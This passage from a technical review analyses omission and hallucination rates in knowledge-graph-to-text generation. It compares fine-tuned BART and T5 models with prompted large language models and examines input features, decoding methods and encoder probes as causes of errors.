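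The BART annotations allow a rough correction of T5-small's error rate on the test set. For BART, 4% of all test texts and 10% of all training texts were flagged only because of false alarms. If the share for T5-small is in that range, between 27% and 33% of its test texts were flagged because of a real error. That is well below BART's 50%, but the comparison involves only one training run per model, with different settings. The 2020 shared task showed no consistent advantage for T5 over BART.

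### Errors in KELM's own texts

KELM's own texts were generated with T5-Large, unlike the BART texts above. Nobody has published a reliable error rate for KELM's texts, and the developers reported only an average rating for meaning.

Efimov-Zhang and colleagues marked individual errors in 60 KELM texts, but they did so to test a detector. They looked for graphs with rare properties, estimated the quality of each text with an automatic metric, and chose ten texts for each graph size from one to six triples so that the scores would differ as much as possible. Very good and very bad texts are therefore overrepresented.

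Their paper does not give the number of faulty texts, but its accuracy and F1 figures imply that about 35 to 40 of the 60 were faulty, if a fully consistent text counts as a positive case. Applying that proportion to all 18 million KELM texts would be a mistake. The detector cannot provide a better estimate yet, since its best version correctly classified only 78% of these 60 texts as consistent or not.

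### Fine-tuned and prompted models since 2025

Recent studies compare fine-tuned encoder-decoders with large decoder-only models, which have no separate encoder and usually work from a prompt. In every study with human annotation, the fine-tuned model left out more than the decoder-only model.

*LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* (Lango and Dušek, 2025) compares a fine-tuned BART, a prompted Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, and a rule-based Python program that GPT-4.1 agents wrote. Six specialists checked outputs for 100 random inputs from the WebNLG test set. They distinguished minor hallucinations, such as a typo in a name, from major ones, meaning facts that the data do not support.

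| System | Omission | Minor hallucination | Major hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, fine-tuned | 25% | 22% | 40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | 6% | 7% | 5% |
| Program written by GPT-4.1 | 6% | 0% | 0% |

BART's omission rate is close to the 30% estimated above for the 2024 model. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems* (2025) reports a similar outcome from an earlier evaluation with 75 WebNLG inputs, in which a rule-based system omitted significantly less than a fine-tuned BART and about as much as a prompted language model.

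T5 does better in the most recent comparison, though it still leaves out more than the prompted model. In *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026) annotated the outputs of a fine-tuned T5-large and Nemotron 3 Ultra for the same 110 graphs from the 2017 version of WebNLG. Nemotron, an open Nvidia model with 550 billion parameters, received three similar training examples in its prompt.

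| Error | T5-large | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| At least one triple omitted | 11 texts | 1 text |
| Contradiction, or damaged name or value | 10 texts | 0 texts |
| Unsupported elaboration | 3 texts | 9 texts |

The difference in omissions is unlikely to be due to chance. A sign test gives a p-value of about 0.006 even if the two models never failed on the same graph. Priyanka and colleagues also counted the texts with any error other than an omission, and the models were close, with 14 for T5-large and 9 for Nemotron (p = 0.36). In these texts, T5-large got names and relations wrong, while Nemotron added plausible details that were not in the graph.

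One person did most of this annotation. A second researcher settled the disputed cases while looking at explanations from two language models that had judged the same texts, which may have influenced the decisions.

The two language models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, also judged the outputs of six systems for the full test set of 1,862 graphs. The table gives DeepSeek's result first and GLM's second:

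| System | Texts with an unfaithful statement | Average share of triples missing |
|---|---|---|
| T5-large, fine-tuned | 17.5% / 12.1% | 4.4% / 3.5% |
| T5Gemma 2, fine-tuned | 23.2% / 16.4% | 4.6% / 3.7% |
| Granite 4.2 30B, prompted | 9.7% / 5.3% | 1.1% / 0.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, prompted | 9.2% / 3.4% | 0.8% / 0.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, prompted | 8.5% / 3.5% | 0.9% / 0.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B, prompted | 4.5% / 2.4% | 0.8% / 0.4% |

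T5Gemma 2 is a recent encoder-decoder that Google built from a decoder-only model. After fine-tuning, it made no fewer errors than T5-large, although it is about ten times the size. Priyanka and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights for it, so full fine-tuning might give a different result.

The omission figures are fairly trustworthy. On the 110 annotated graphs, T5-large produced 11 texts with an omission, of which one judge found 10 and the other found 9. They also flagged 6 and 4 other texts, respectively, that expressed a triple wrongly or without a qualifier. The figures for unfaithful statements are less complete, because the judges caught only one of the twelve elaborations that human annotators had marked. These figures mostly reflect contradictions and damaged names, so they make the prompted models look better than they are.

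BLEU ranks the systems differently. T5-large had the highest score on this test set, at 58.6, compared with 55.5 for Nemotron.

Fine-tuning may cause part of the difference in the kinds of error, regardless of architecture. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) compares decoder-only Qwen3 models before and after fine-tuning on WebNLG, using Gemini 2.5 Pro to count the errors in texts the models wrote from Wikidata. For the 32-billion-parameter version, fine-tuning reduced the total number of errors from 0.53 to 0.38 per text. Statements that Gemini could not check against the data fell from 0.28 to 0.03 per text, but incorrect facts rose from 0.11 to 0.17 and misleading statements from 0.04 to 0.14. The count has no separate category for omissions.

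### Counterfactual and fictional triples

Prompted models could have an unfair advantage on WebNLG because their training data may include its facts or texts. The GEM 2024 shared task tested this with factual triples, counterfactual triples whose entities were switched, and fictional triples with invented entities. Given a counterfactual triple, a model might state the real fact instead of the one in the input.

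Lango and Dušek ran their systems on all three sets. They used Llama 3.3 as the judge, so it also judged its own texts. The table gives the share of texts with an omission, followed by the share with an unsupported fact:

| System | WebNLG | GEM factual | GEM counterfactual | GEM fictional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, fine-tuned | 53% / 51% | 51% / 53% | 62% / 61% | 60% / 58% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | 8% / 4% | 8% / 3% | 8% / 21% | 10% / 2% |
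| Program written by GPT-4.1 | 11% / 3% | 11% / 3% | 13% / 7% | 10% / 4% |

The rates themselves are not reliable. On WebNLG, the judge reported omissions in 53% of BART's texts, but the human annotators found them in only 25% of their sample.

Llama's omissions hardly changed between factual and counterfactual triples, but its unsupported facts rose from 3% to 21%. Llama may have replaced false facts with true ones from its training data. As the judge, it may also have rejected texts because they contradicted that data. The Python program's rate also rose, from 3% to 7%, even though the program has no memory of the facts, which suggests that the judge's errors explain part of Llama's increase.

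A larger study suggests that the effect on current models is small. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) took little-known facts about Czech and Slovak topics and made counterfactual and fictional versions of them. Nine open-weight models turned the triples into English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian text. Kimi K3, another language model, rated each text for faithfulness from 1 to 5. The average was 4.49 for factual input, 4.46 for fictional and 4.44 for counterfactual.

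Even this difference of 0.05 may come from the judge. On 648 texts that people had also rated, Kimi's scores were too high by 0.35 for factual input but by only 0.16 for counterfactual input. The gap between these two errors, 0.19, is about four times as large as the difference of 0.05. If the judge had been DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, which agreed less well with people, the difference would have been 0.18. A similar problem could explain some of the increase for Llama on the GEM data.

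Models sometimes override the input. When the triples dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote the true year, 1620. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl because he had not been born yet.

The largest models in the study, Qwen3.5 122B and gpt-oss-120b, rarely omitted facts. Kimi marked an omission in 0.3% to 0.5% of their texts, depending on whether the model that wrote the text had classified the input as factual, fictional or counterfactual. For the three smallest models, with about 2 to 5 billion parameters, the range was 7% to 10%. These figures combine all four languages, and Upper Sorbian was much harder for the small models than English.

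### Which rates can be compared

Comparisons are safest between systems that received the same inputs and had the same annotators. For omissions, two of the studies allow this. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for each rate:

| Study | System | Texts with an omission | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lango and Dušek | BART, fine-tuned | 25 of 100 | 17–35% |
| Lango and Dušek | Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | 6 of 100 | 2–13% |
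| Priyanka and colleagues | T5-large, fine-tuned | 11 of 110 | 5–17% |
| Priyanka and colleagues | Nemotron 3 Ultra, prompted | 1 of 110 | 0–5% |

Within each study, the prompted model clearly omits less than the fine-tuned one. Differences between the two studies do not establish that T5 omits less than BART, or Nemotron less than Llama, because the intervals for the two prompted models overlap and differences between the samples can affect the error rate more than the choice of model. Priyanka and colleagues deliberately included graphs with six or seven triples, while Lango and Dušek drew theirs at random. According to the DeepSeek judge, T5-large omitted a triple in 3% of its texts for graphs with one or two triples and in 27% for graphs with four or more. The same model can therefore have a much higher error rate on a sample with more large graphs.

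The recalculated rates for the 2024 BART corpus belong in a separate group because they cover entities but not wrong relations, which Priyanka and colleagues mark as contradictions. They are closest to the corrected rates from the 2020 shared task, which also cover missing entities. Both sets of rates come from the same test inputs, so a cautious comparison is possible. About 4% of FBConvAI's texts lacked an entity, compared with roughly 30% for the 2024 model with one text per input, even though both started from BART.

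Converting Yin and Wan's penalties into any of these rates would require guessing the severity of each error, and the average number of errors per text in the Qwen3 comparison does not show how many texts had at least one. Rates from different language-model judges should not be combined, because judges can differ widely on the same texts. DeepSeek and GLM were given the same T5-large texts and the same questions, but one labelled almost 50% more texts unfaithful than the other.

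## Inputs and training data that lead to errors

BART and T5 make far more errors on inputs that differ from their fine-tuning data, but such inputs usually differ in several ways at once. The entities and properties may be new, and the property names may be hard to understand. The size and order of the input, the model's knowledge from pretraining, and mistakes in the training texts could also contribute to errors. The evidence for these explanations varies a lot in quality, and much of it consists of BLEU scores rather than error counts.

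### Twelve features of an entity

Faille and colleagues tested several explanations together on their annotated BART texts. They trained a logistic regression to predict whether a text would omit or distort a given entity. This method gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features and turns the sum into a probability:

P(error) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)))

The *x* values are the features, the *w* values are their weights, and *b* is a constant. There were twelve features:

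- Input: the number of triples and the category, such as Athlete or Food.
- Place of the entity in the input: the position where it first occurs, how often it occurs, and whether it is a subject, an object or both.
- The entity itself: its DBpedia type, its length in characters, whether it is a date, whether it is a number, and two descriptions of its spelling (the pattern of capitals, small letters and digits, and the pattern of vowels and consonants).
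- Training data: how often the entity occurs in the WebNLG training set.

The researchers trained the regression on 90% of the errors, tested it on the rest, and averaged the results of three runs. These are the F1 scores:

| Error to predict | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Distortion | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Either | 0.72 | 0.76 |

For distortions, the most useful features were the position where the entity first appears, its number of occurrences, its role as subject or object, and the number of triples. Faille and colleagues do not give the direction of these effects, so it is unclear, for example, whether entities near the end of the input are distorted more often.

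The score for omissions may be no better than guessing. If a quarter of the tested entities were omissions, a program that labelled every entity an omission would have a precision of 0.25, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.40. The corpus contains almost the same number of omissions (9,096) and distortions (9,034), so frequency probably doesn't explain the higher score for distortions. Predicting whether an entity has either error is easier, partly because combining the two roughly doubles the share of entities with an error.

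The regression did no better on its training data than on the test data, so more examples of the same kind would probably not help much. A weighted sum of these twelve features does not separate omitted entities from the others. Faille and colleagues conclude that the necessary information lies in "more complex non-linear features", which is possible. For example, a long name might be more likely to be omitted only when it comes late in a large input, and a weighted sum cannot express that combination.

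But the result does not rule out simpler possibilities. None of the twelve features describes the property, so the regression could not detect whether BART tends to skip certain properties. The regression also used texts that a program had already flagged, most of which contained an error. An unfamiliar category could make a faulty text much more likely without helping to predict which of its entities the model will omit.

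### Unfamiliar entities, categories and properties

New entities do not necessarily cause errors. In the 2020 shared task, FBConvAI's BART system did as well on them as on familiar ones, although NILC's did not.

New categories are harder to study because they usually bring new entities and new properties with them. Ribeiro, Schmitt and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Pretrained Language Models for Graph-to-Text Generation*, fine-tuned five models on the 2017 version of WebNLG and calculated BLEU separately for seen and unseen categories:

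| Model | Seen categories | Unseen categories |
|---|---|---|
| BART-base | 62.7 | 41.5 |
| BART-large | 63.5 | 44.0 |
| T5-small | 65.1 | 45.4 |
| T5-base | 64.6 | 52.6 |
| T5-large | 64.7 | 53.7 |

The models' BLEU scores are almost equal on seen categories but differ by up to twelve points on unseen ones. Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that the models lacked training examples of how to word new properties, such as "party", which links a politician to a political party. BLEU scores cannot be used to confirm this, because BLEU also penalises correct paraphrases.

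Keymanesh, Benton and Dredze (2022) looked at properties directly in *What Makes Data-to-Text Generation Hard for Pretrained Language Models?* They fine-tuned T5-large on DART, a dataset that combines WebNLG and E2E with facts from Wikipedia and has 4,221 properties in its training data. They then compared 271 test examples whose properties were all absent from the training data with the rest of the test set. They also ranked test examples by how similar the triples were to the human-written text, and compared the top 10%, which they called easy, with the bottom 10%, which they called hard.

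| Test examples | Number | BLEU | METEOR | TER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one familiar property | 4,826 | 48.4 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Only new properties | 271 | 43.5 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Easy | 510 | 70.5 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| Hard | 510 | 38.3 | 0.35 | 0.59 |

METEOR is a word-overlap score that also accepts different forms of a word. TER measures how much editing the output needs to match the reference, so a lower score is better.

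Only the BLEU scores support the conclusion by Keymanesh and colleagues that T5's performance "drops significantly on unseen predicates". METEOR and TER are slightly better for unseen predicates, and three other metrics show no consistent drop.

The gap between easy and hard examples is much larger, but partly because of how the test is designed. A model that stays close to the triples will also match a reference that closely resembles them. Some of the hard references also omit triples or contain unsupported facts, and a faithful output gets a low score against those. The comparison shows that T5 has trouble matching heavily reworded references, but not that it omits more facts from those inputs.

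Two of the researchers also rated 50 random outputs for missing and invented content, but they did not report these ratings by type of input, so this experiment provides no error count for new properties.

### Unclear property names

A property that is new to a model can still be easy to express if its label is clear. "Duration" needs little explanation, but "parent" could mean that the subject is the parent of the object or the reverse. Kasner, Konstas and Dušek (2022) studied this problem in *Mind the Labels* using single triples, so the model had only one relation to express.

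To build a dataset called Rel2Text, researchers collected triples for 1,522 properties from three large knowledge graphs, DBpedia, Wikidata and YAGO, and asked crowdworkers to write a sentence for each triple. They checked all 8,265 sentences by hand and kept 4,097 correct ones. People also had trouble with the task, and 27% of their sentences had a wrong meaning, contained a major language error or made no sense.

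The researchers fine-tuned BART-base on Rel2Text, WebNLG or KELM. They tested it only on properties that were absent from all three training sets and were not near-synonyms of properties in them. In some versions, they hid the property names or added short descriptions from the knowledge graphs. The table gives the average probability of entailment between the output and the human-written sentence, and how many of the 100 outputs that annotators checked had a wrong meaning.

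| Training data and input | Entailment | Wrong meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Rel2Text | 92% | 24 |
| WebNLG | 89% | 25 |
| KELM | 91% | 25 |
| Rel2Text, 100 examples only | 83% | 41 |
| Rel2Text, with descriptions added | 92% | 24 |
| Rel2Text, with descriptions instead of names | 85% | – |
| Rel2Text, names hidden during training only | 83% | – |
| Rel2Text, names hidden during testing only | 67% | – |
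| Rel2Text, names always hidden | 57% | 78 |

The paper's table of manual counts gives 24 for the version with 100 examples and 41 for the one with descriptions, but its text describes the opposite result. The two rows were probably swapped, so the table above follows the text.

Kasner and colleagues call the models "surprisingly robust" on new properties, mainly because of the entailment scores, but about a quarter of the outputs were wrong in the manual counts. Copying the triple word for word also scores 91% on entailment, so a sentence that leaves the relation unclear can still score highly.

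The annotators also marked whether each property name was unclear, which 29 of the 100 were. The published counts make it possible to compare the error rates:

| Training data | Wrong meaning, unclear name | Wrong meaning, clear name |
|---|---|---|
| Rel2Text | 10 of 29 (34%) | 14 of 71 (20%) |
| WebNLG | 15 of 29 (52%) | 10 of 71 (14%) |
| KELM | 10 of 29 (34%) | 15 of 71 (21%) |

Unclear names are associated with more errors in all three rows, but only the difference for WebNLG is too large to attribute to chance. A model trained on WebNLG may have more trouble guessing what an unclear name means because the dataset has only 411 properties. However, the annotators saw the outputs when they judged the names, so a wrong output may have made them more likely to call a name unclear.

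The relation name "highest" links a mountain range to its highest mountain. The model trained on WebNLG wrote "The Kalatungan Mountain Range is the highest of Mount Kalatuna", which gets the relation wrong and misspells Mount Kalatungan.

Entities absent from the training data seem to have caused few errors here other than misspellings. Only about 1% of the test entities occur in the training data of Rel2Text and WebNLG, compared with about half for KELM, yet the three models got the meaning wrong equally often.

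#### Reversed relations

Swapping subject and object was fairly rare in this test, with two to eight swaps per 100 outputs from models given the property names. Kasner and colleagues point out that few of their examples were likely to cause this mistake. It is more likely when both entities are of the same kind. In an example from *Think While You Write (2023)*, the input gave Carnival Corporation as the parent company of Costa Crociere, but a model using beam search wrote that Costa Crociere was the parent company of Carnival.

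Larger models can have this problem too. In a pilot test for *Using Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Natural Language Generation from Knowledge Graphs* (2023), Axelsson and Skantze noticed that both ChatGPT and crowdworkers often confused the direction of "mother", "father", "child" and "godparent". They renamed these properties "has mother", "has father" and so on before the main experiment.

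#### Why descriptions did not help

Adding a description barely changed the entailment score, and replacing the name with the description made it worse. Similarly, when Keymanesh and colleagues added dictionary definitions to T5's input, BLEU for new properties rose only from 43.5 to 43.8. They suspect that many definitions explained names that were already clear, and that the obscure names had no definitions. Neither experiment tested rewriting a name to make its direction explicit, as in "has mother".

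### The number of triples

Texts generated from larger inputs are more likely to contain an error, partly because a model that omits a fixed share of triples has more chances to omit one.

Larger inputs give the model more triples to omit, but the risk of omitting each triple also appears to grow with the size of the input. By one judge's count, Priyanka and colleagues' T5-large model had an omission in 3% of texts for one or two triples, but in 27% for four or more. If the model omitted each triple independently with a probability of 3%, only 1 − 0.97⁷ = 19% of texts would have an omission even with seven triples, the WebNLG maximum. Large inputs may also be harder in other ways.

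Among prompted models, the effect of the number of triples on faithfulness varies by model. Kochelka and colleagues grouped their faithfulness ratings, which run from 1 to 5, by the number of triples. The average over nine models fell from 4.53 for one triple to 4.36 for four to nine. The rating for Qwen3 1.7B, the smallest model, fell from 3.69 to 3.25, but gpt-oss-120b stayed at about 4.95. A second judge's ratings declined for every model, including the largest.

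Larger models can also omit most of their input. Howcroft, Watson and colleagues (2024) report in *Exploring the impact of data representation on neural data-to-text generation* that Llama 3 70B sometimes expressed only one of five properties.

### The order and format of the triples

Faille and colleagues' BART model often wrote a different text when they changed the order of the triples, so its output for one order is weak evidence of what it would write for another. Reordering did not necessarily cause errors, because two texts may differ only in harmless wording.

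Ribeiro and colleagues replaced the markers for subject, property and object with a neutral separator, then shuffled all the names and properties into one random list, so the input no longer showed which entities belonged together. T5-small fine-tuned and tested on such lists scored 61.5 BLEU on WebNLG, only 1.9 points below the 63.4 of a version that received the triples in order.

The John E Blaha example shows how this is possible. Even in a shuffled list, only San Antonio can be the birthplace and only 1942-08-26 the birth date. The order is needed when two entities could fill the same role, such as two albums, one of which followed the other. BLEU hardly penalises swapping them, so the small drop in score may understate the increase in wrong relations.

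The effect of shuffling depends on the data. It reduced BLEU from 36.8 to 15.6 on abstract meaning representations, which describe the structure of a single sentence as a graph. These graphs are more complex, and their sentences are harder to guess from general knowledge.

The exact format seems to matter less, as long as the model can tell the parts apart. When Ribeiro and colleagues replaced the special markers with neutral separators, BLEU fell by only about 2% to 4%. Howcroft and colleagues compared triples with a list of attributes and values for the same facts. On WebNLG, raters found that GPT-4o's texts omitted 4% of the content with triples and 6% with attributes. Llama 3's texts omitted 7% and 10%, respectively. A neural model that the researchers trained on WebNLG without pretraining omitted 36% with either format.

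The researchers found no significant effect of the format, but they describe a significance test only for fluency. They also didn't test BART or T5, so their results don't show whether the lack of separators harmed the BART models of NILC and of Faille and colleagues.

### Knowledge from pretraining

A model that can reconstruct a fact from a shuffled list may also rely on facts memorized in training when the input is in order. This would help when the input is true and hurt when it is wrong, fictional or more recent than the training data.

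Ribeiro and colleagues tested models on true triples with the subject and object swapped. Given a triple with the United States as part of California, the T5-small model trained on ordered triples reproduced the false claim. Given one with the United States as part of Amarillo, Texas, the same model generated "Amarillo, Texas is part of the United States".

The model trained on shuffled lists corrected both statements, which Ribeiro and colleagues present as further evidence. But a swapped triple contains the same names as the original, so shuffling removes any sign of the swap from this model's input. The evidence that memory overrides a readable input is therefore limited to a few examples from the other model. That model's memory could also come from fine-tuning, since WebNLG contains many facts about American cities.

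#### Later tests with false and fictional facts

Axelsson and Skantze ran a larger test in 2023 with ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5. They took 70 Wikidata graphs about people, each with seven triples, and made a counterfactual and a fictional version of each graph by replacing the entities. The crowdworkers hired to check the texts hardly agreed with each other, so the researchers labelled the triples themselves.

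| Input | Expressed | Omitted | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 471 | 2 | 17 |
| Counterfactual | 470 | 8 | 12 |
| Fictional | 468 | 13 | 9 |

Axelsson and Skantze conclude that a model's knowledge affects how likely it is to misstate or omit a fact. The kind of error changed with the input, and the difference between factual and fictional input was statistically significant, but the total number of errors hardly changed, at 19, 20 and 22 out of 490 triples. ChatGPT also contradicted the counterfactual input less often than the factual input, although one would expect it to do so more often if it were correcting false facts.

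The closest evidence for a fine-tuned model comes from Lango and Dušek's test of BART. The share of texts in which the judge reported omissions was about ten percentage points higher for both counterfactual and fictional input than for factual input. There are no true facts about fictional entities to conflict with the input, so unfamiliar combinations of names may explain the increase better than a conflict with memory.

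Kochelka and colleagues found that counterfactual input had almost no effect on prompted models. They repeated the test with a prompt that told the models to treat every triple as authoritative and not to correct it. The average rating changed by only 0.012 points, and 88% of the texts kept the same score.

However, the models probably did not know many of the Czech and Slovak facts in this test. When the researchers asked them whether an input was factual, counterfactual or fictional, the best model was right 54% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. A model that never learned a fact cannot override the input with a memory of it. The small difference is therefore reassuring for obscure facts, but it is weaker evidence about famous ones, such as the date of a well-known battle.

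### Errors in the reference texts

Fine-tuning can also teach a model to omit facts, because it trains the model to imitate the human-written text even when that text leaves out a triple.

Some WebNLG texts left out triples they were meant to express. For version 3.0, Castro Ferreira and colleagues corrected spelling mistakes in about 5,600 texts, equal to about 14% of the current training and development texts, and added missing triples to some. They do not say how many texts lacked a triple, so the 14% is not an omission rate.

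In a rough estimate by Howcroft and colleagues, raters marked 4% of the input content as missing from a sample of the older human-written WebNLG texts and 3% as incorrect. The real figures may be lower, because the researchers noticed that the worst-rated model outputs on another dataset were often more accurate than the raters had reported.

DART is probably worse. Keymanesh and colleagues describe references that skip one or more triples as "a common occurrence" there. In their ratings of 50 examples, they scored each text from 1 to 5 for how clearly it had a problem:

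| Text | Invented content | Missing content |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written reference | 1.53 | 1.19 |
| T5-large | 1.16 | 1.23 |

A model's error rates can differ from those in its training data. T5's output had less invented content than the texts it was trained to imitate, and about the same amount of missing content. If writers add unrelated details at random, no single detail becomes probable enough for the model to generate it.

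Omissions may not cancel out in the same way, because every omission at the end of a text trains the model to produce the same token, the end marker. Suppose that after a certain sentence, 20% of the references stop and the other 80% continue with the last fact, using eight different opening words equally often. A model that learned these frequencies would give each opening word a probability of 10% and the end marker 20%, so greedy decoding would stop there every time, although most references include the fact. How often this happens in practice is unknown, but even occasional omissions in the references could matter.

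Keymanesh and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser as evidence that noisy training texts can lead to missing or invented content. Measuring this effect requires fine-tuning the same model once on the original texts and once on the corrected texts, then counting errors on the same test inputs. Comparing the 2017 and 2020 WebNLG shared tasks cannot isolate the effect of the corrections, because too much else changed between them.

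## Testing whether decoding or the encoder is responsible

The features of an input only partly explain why BART omits or distorts an entity. Within the model, the encoder may represent the entity poorly, the decoder may give its tokens too little probability, or the decoding method may choose other tokens. In their 2024 study, Faille and colleagues compared decoding methods and then searched the encoder's output for traces of the errors. They concluded that the encoder loses some information. The encoder's output does help to predict errors, but an encoder that loses nothing could produce similar results.

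### Changing the decoding method

The researchers generated texts for the 1,779 WebNLG test inputs with greedy decoding, beam search (beam size 5), top-k sampling (*k* = 50) and top-p sampling (*p* = 0.9). If the decoding method caused most omissions, changing it should change which entities are omitted.

To compare two methods, they calculated the intersection over union (IoU) for each input:

IoU = entities omitted with both methods / entities omitted with at least one method

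For example, if greedy decoding omits John E Blaha's birth date and occupation, and beam search omits only his birth date, the IoU is 0.5 because one of the two omitted entities is missing from both texts. An IoU of 1 means that both texts omit the same entities, and 0 means that no entity is missing from both.

Annotators labelled the texts for 500 of the inputs, or 2,000 texts in total. These are the mean values:

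| Methods compared | Omissions | Distortions |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and beam search | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Greedy and top-k | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Greedy and top-p | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Beam search and top-k | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Beam search and top-p | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Top-k and top-p | 0.63 | 0.79 |

The median was 1.0 for every comparison except omissions with greedy decoding and top-k, where it was 0.5. So in most comparisons, at least half of the inputs had identical errors with both methods. Faille and colleagues conclude that the decoding method is probably not the main cause of omissions, and that it matters even less for distortions.

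That conclusion is plausible, but the overlap may be smaller than it looks. When neither text has an omission, the IoU is zero divided by zero, and the paper does not explain how the researchers handled such cases. Counting them as perfect agreement would raise the mean. For example, if each method left omissions in 30% of its texts, at least 40% of the inputs would have no omissions with either method, so the mean would be at least 0.40 even if the two methods never omitted the same entity.

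The comparison also doesn't measure how much omissions vary between runs of the same sampling method. Both sampling methods choose tokens at random, so two runs of top-p would produce different omissions too. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference between top-p and another method comes from the method itself.

The automatic checker failed to detect at least one entity in 844 texts from greedy decoding, 985 from beam search, 980 from top-k and 974 from top-p. The last three methods each produced at least 15% more such texts than greedy decoding, a difference too large to attribute to chance, although Faille and colleagues call the numbers very similar.

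Beam search looks for texts with a high overall probability, so its result suggests that BART often gives incomplete texts a high probability. Length could be one reason, because each extra token multiplies a text's probability by a number below one, which can favour texts that stop early.

### Why the decoder is still a suspect

A decoding method only picks from the probabilities that the decoder computes, and all four methods used the same decoder.

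Suppose a text has reached "born in" and the decoder's cross-attention gives little weight to the vectors for "San Antonio". The decoder may then give the city's name a low probability, and all four decoding methods will tend to omit it. Their omissions would overlap even though the encoder had represented the city well. High overlap therefore suggests that the model is responsible rather than the decoding method, but it does not show whether the problem is in the encoder or the decoder. Faille and colleagues studied the encoder and left the decoder's layers for future work.

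Their comparison is also evidence that the encoder often keeps the entities that BART omits. The encoder processes the triples before decoding begins, so its output is the same for all four methods. If greedy decoding omits a date and beam search produces it correctly, the encoder's output must have contained enough information to produce the date.

The mean IoU was 0.53 to 0.63, so on average 37% to 47% of the entities omitted with at least one of two methods were not omitted with the other. The share is higher if error-free texts raised the mean. Some of these entities may have appeared in a distorted form, and the decoder could occasionally guess one, such as Turkey from Istanbul, but it could hardly guess a rare name or an exact date. The encoder may have represented these entities weakly, but it had kept the information for many of them.

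### A probe without trained parameters

Faille and colleagues examined the encoder directly with two probes, which test whether a piece of information can be read from a model's internal representations. The simpler probe needs no training and relies on the idea that if the encoder represents an entity only weakly, removing that entity should barely change the encoder's output.

The probe works as follows for a graph with at least one omitted and one mentioned entity:

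1. Encode the whole graph. Average the token vectors within each entity and property, then average the results into a single vector of 1,024 numbers, called *g*.
2. Replace an omitted entity with the special token that stands for unknown text, and encode the graph again. Call the new vector *g∖o*.
3. Do the same for each of the *K* mentioned entities, which gives the vectors *g∖m₁* to *g∖m_K*.
4. Compare each new vector with *g* using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows.

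The probe then tests this inequality:

sim(g, g∖o) > (1/K) × Σₖ sim(g, g∖mₖ)

The inequality holds if removing the omitted entity changes the graph's vector less than removing a mentioned entity does on average. For distortions, the comparison uses the distorted entity instead of the omitted one. The researchers expected the inequality to hold in about 50% of cases if the encoder treated both kinds of entity alike.

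The table gives the percentage of cases in which the inequality held. The last two columns use automatic labels, so they refer to undetected entities.

| Inputs | BART, omissions | BART, distortions | BART, undetected | T5-small, undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 68 | 44 | 66 | 89 |
| WebNLG training | 64 | 70 | 83 | 84 |
| WebNLG development | 72 | 68 | 85 | 84 |
| WebNLG test, seen | 61 | 47 | 56 | 88 |
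| WebNLG test, unseen | 52 | 45 | 44 | 81 |
| KELM | 77 | 47 | 65 | 91 |

The overall result for omissions, 68%, is consistent with a weak signal, but the result on unseen WebNLG data is only 52%. Faille and colleagues suggest that the encoder represents unfamiliar graphs less distinctly. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the KELM graphs are also unfamiliar and have the highest result, 77%.

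For distortions, the overall result is 44%, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They infer that the encoder represents distorted and omitted entities differently. But the results for the two kinds of error differ only on the test and KELM inputs. On the training and development inputs, both are between 64% and 72%.

The 44% also looks inconsistent with the other figures, because it is lower than the result for every part of the data, and an average cannot be lower than all of its parts. Either the parts leave out some of the data or one of the figures is wrong.

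#### Why 50% may be the wrong baseline

A graph's main subject usually occurs in several triples and most other entities in only one, so replacing the subject everywhere changes more of the input than replacing another entity. The expected value of 50%, which would be right if the entities were interchangeable, therefore doesn't apply.

The three triples about Blaha show the effect. Suppose that replacing "John E Blaha" in all three lowers the similarity to 0.80, while replacing any one of his birthplace (San Antonio), birth date or occupation lowers it to 0.95. If the text omits San Antonio, the average for the three mentioned entities is (0.80 + 0.95 + 0.95) / 3 = 0.90. San Antonio's 0.95 is higher, so the inequality holds even though the encoder treats San Antonio exactly like the date and the occupation. It would also hold if the text omitted the date or the occupation instead, so an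 entity chosen at random would pass the test in three cases out of four.

This could also explain the low result for distortions. Nurhan Atasoy, whose name BART distorted, occurs in four of the five triples in her graph. Replacing her name everywhere would change the graph's vector a lot, so her name would probably fail the test. The logistic regression on input features is consistent with this explanation, since an entity's number of occurrences was among the most useful features for predicting distortions.

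A fairer test would compare only entities that occur the same number of times, or run the probe on an encoder with random weights to find the real baseline. Faille and colleagues report neither, so the 68% for BART is weak evidence that the encoder represents omitted entities poorly. The 89% for T5-small is more striking but needs the same check.

### A trained classifier

The second probe is a small neural network that receives the average vector of a graph and the representation of one entity. It predicts whether BART's text will mention that entity correctly. BART does not change while the probe is trained.

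The researchers used texts with at least one omission, 70% for training, 15% for tuning and 15% for testing. Some omitted and distorted entities in the test set did not occur in the training set. The following table gives the results for a two-layer network, which worked better than a single-layer one. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty entities and the share of correct entities that the network classified correctly, so guessing gives about 0.5.

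| What the network predicts | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BART omits the entity | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| BART distorts the entity | 0.79 | 0.79 or 0.84 |
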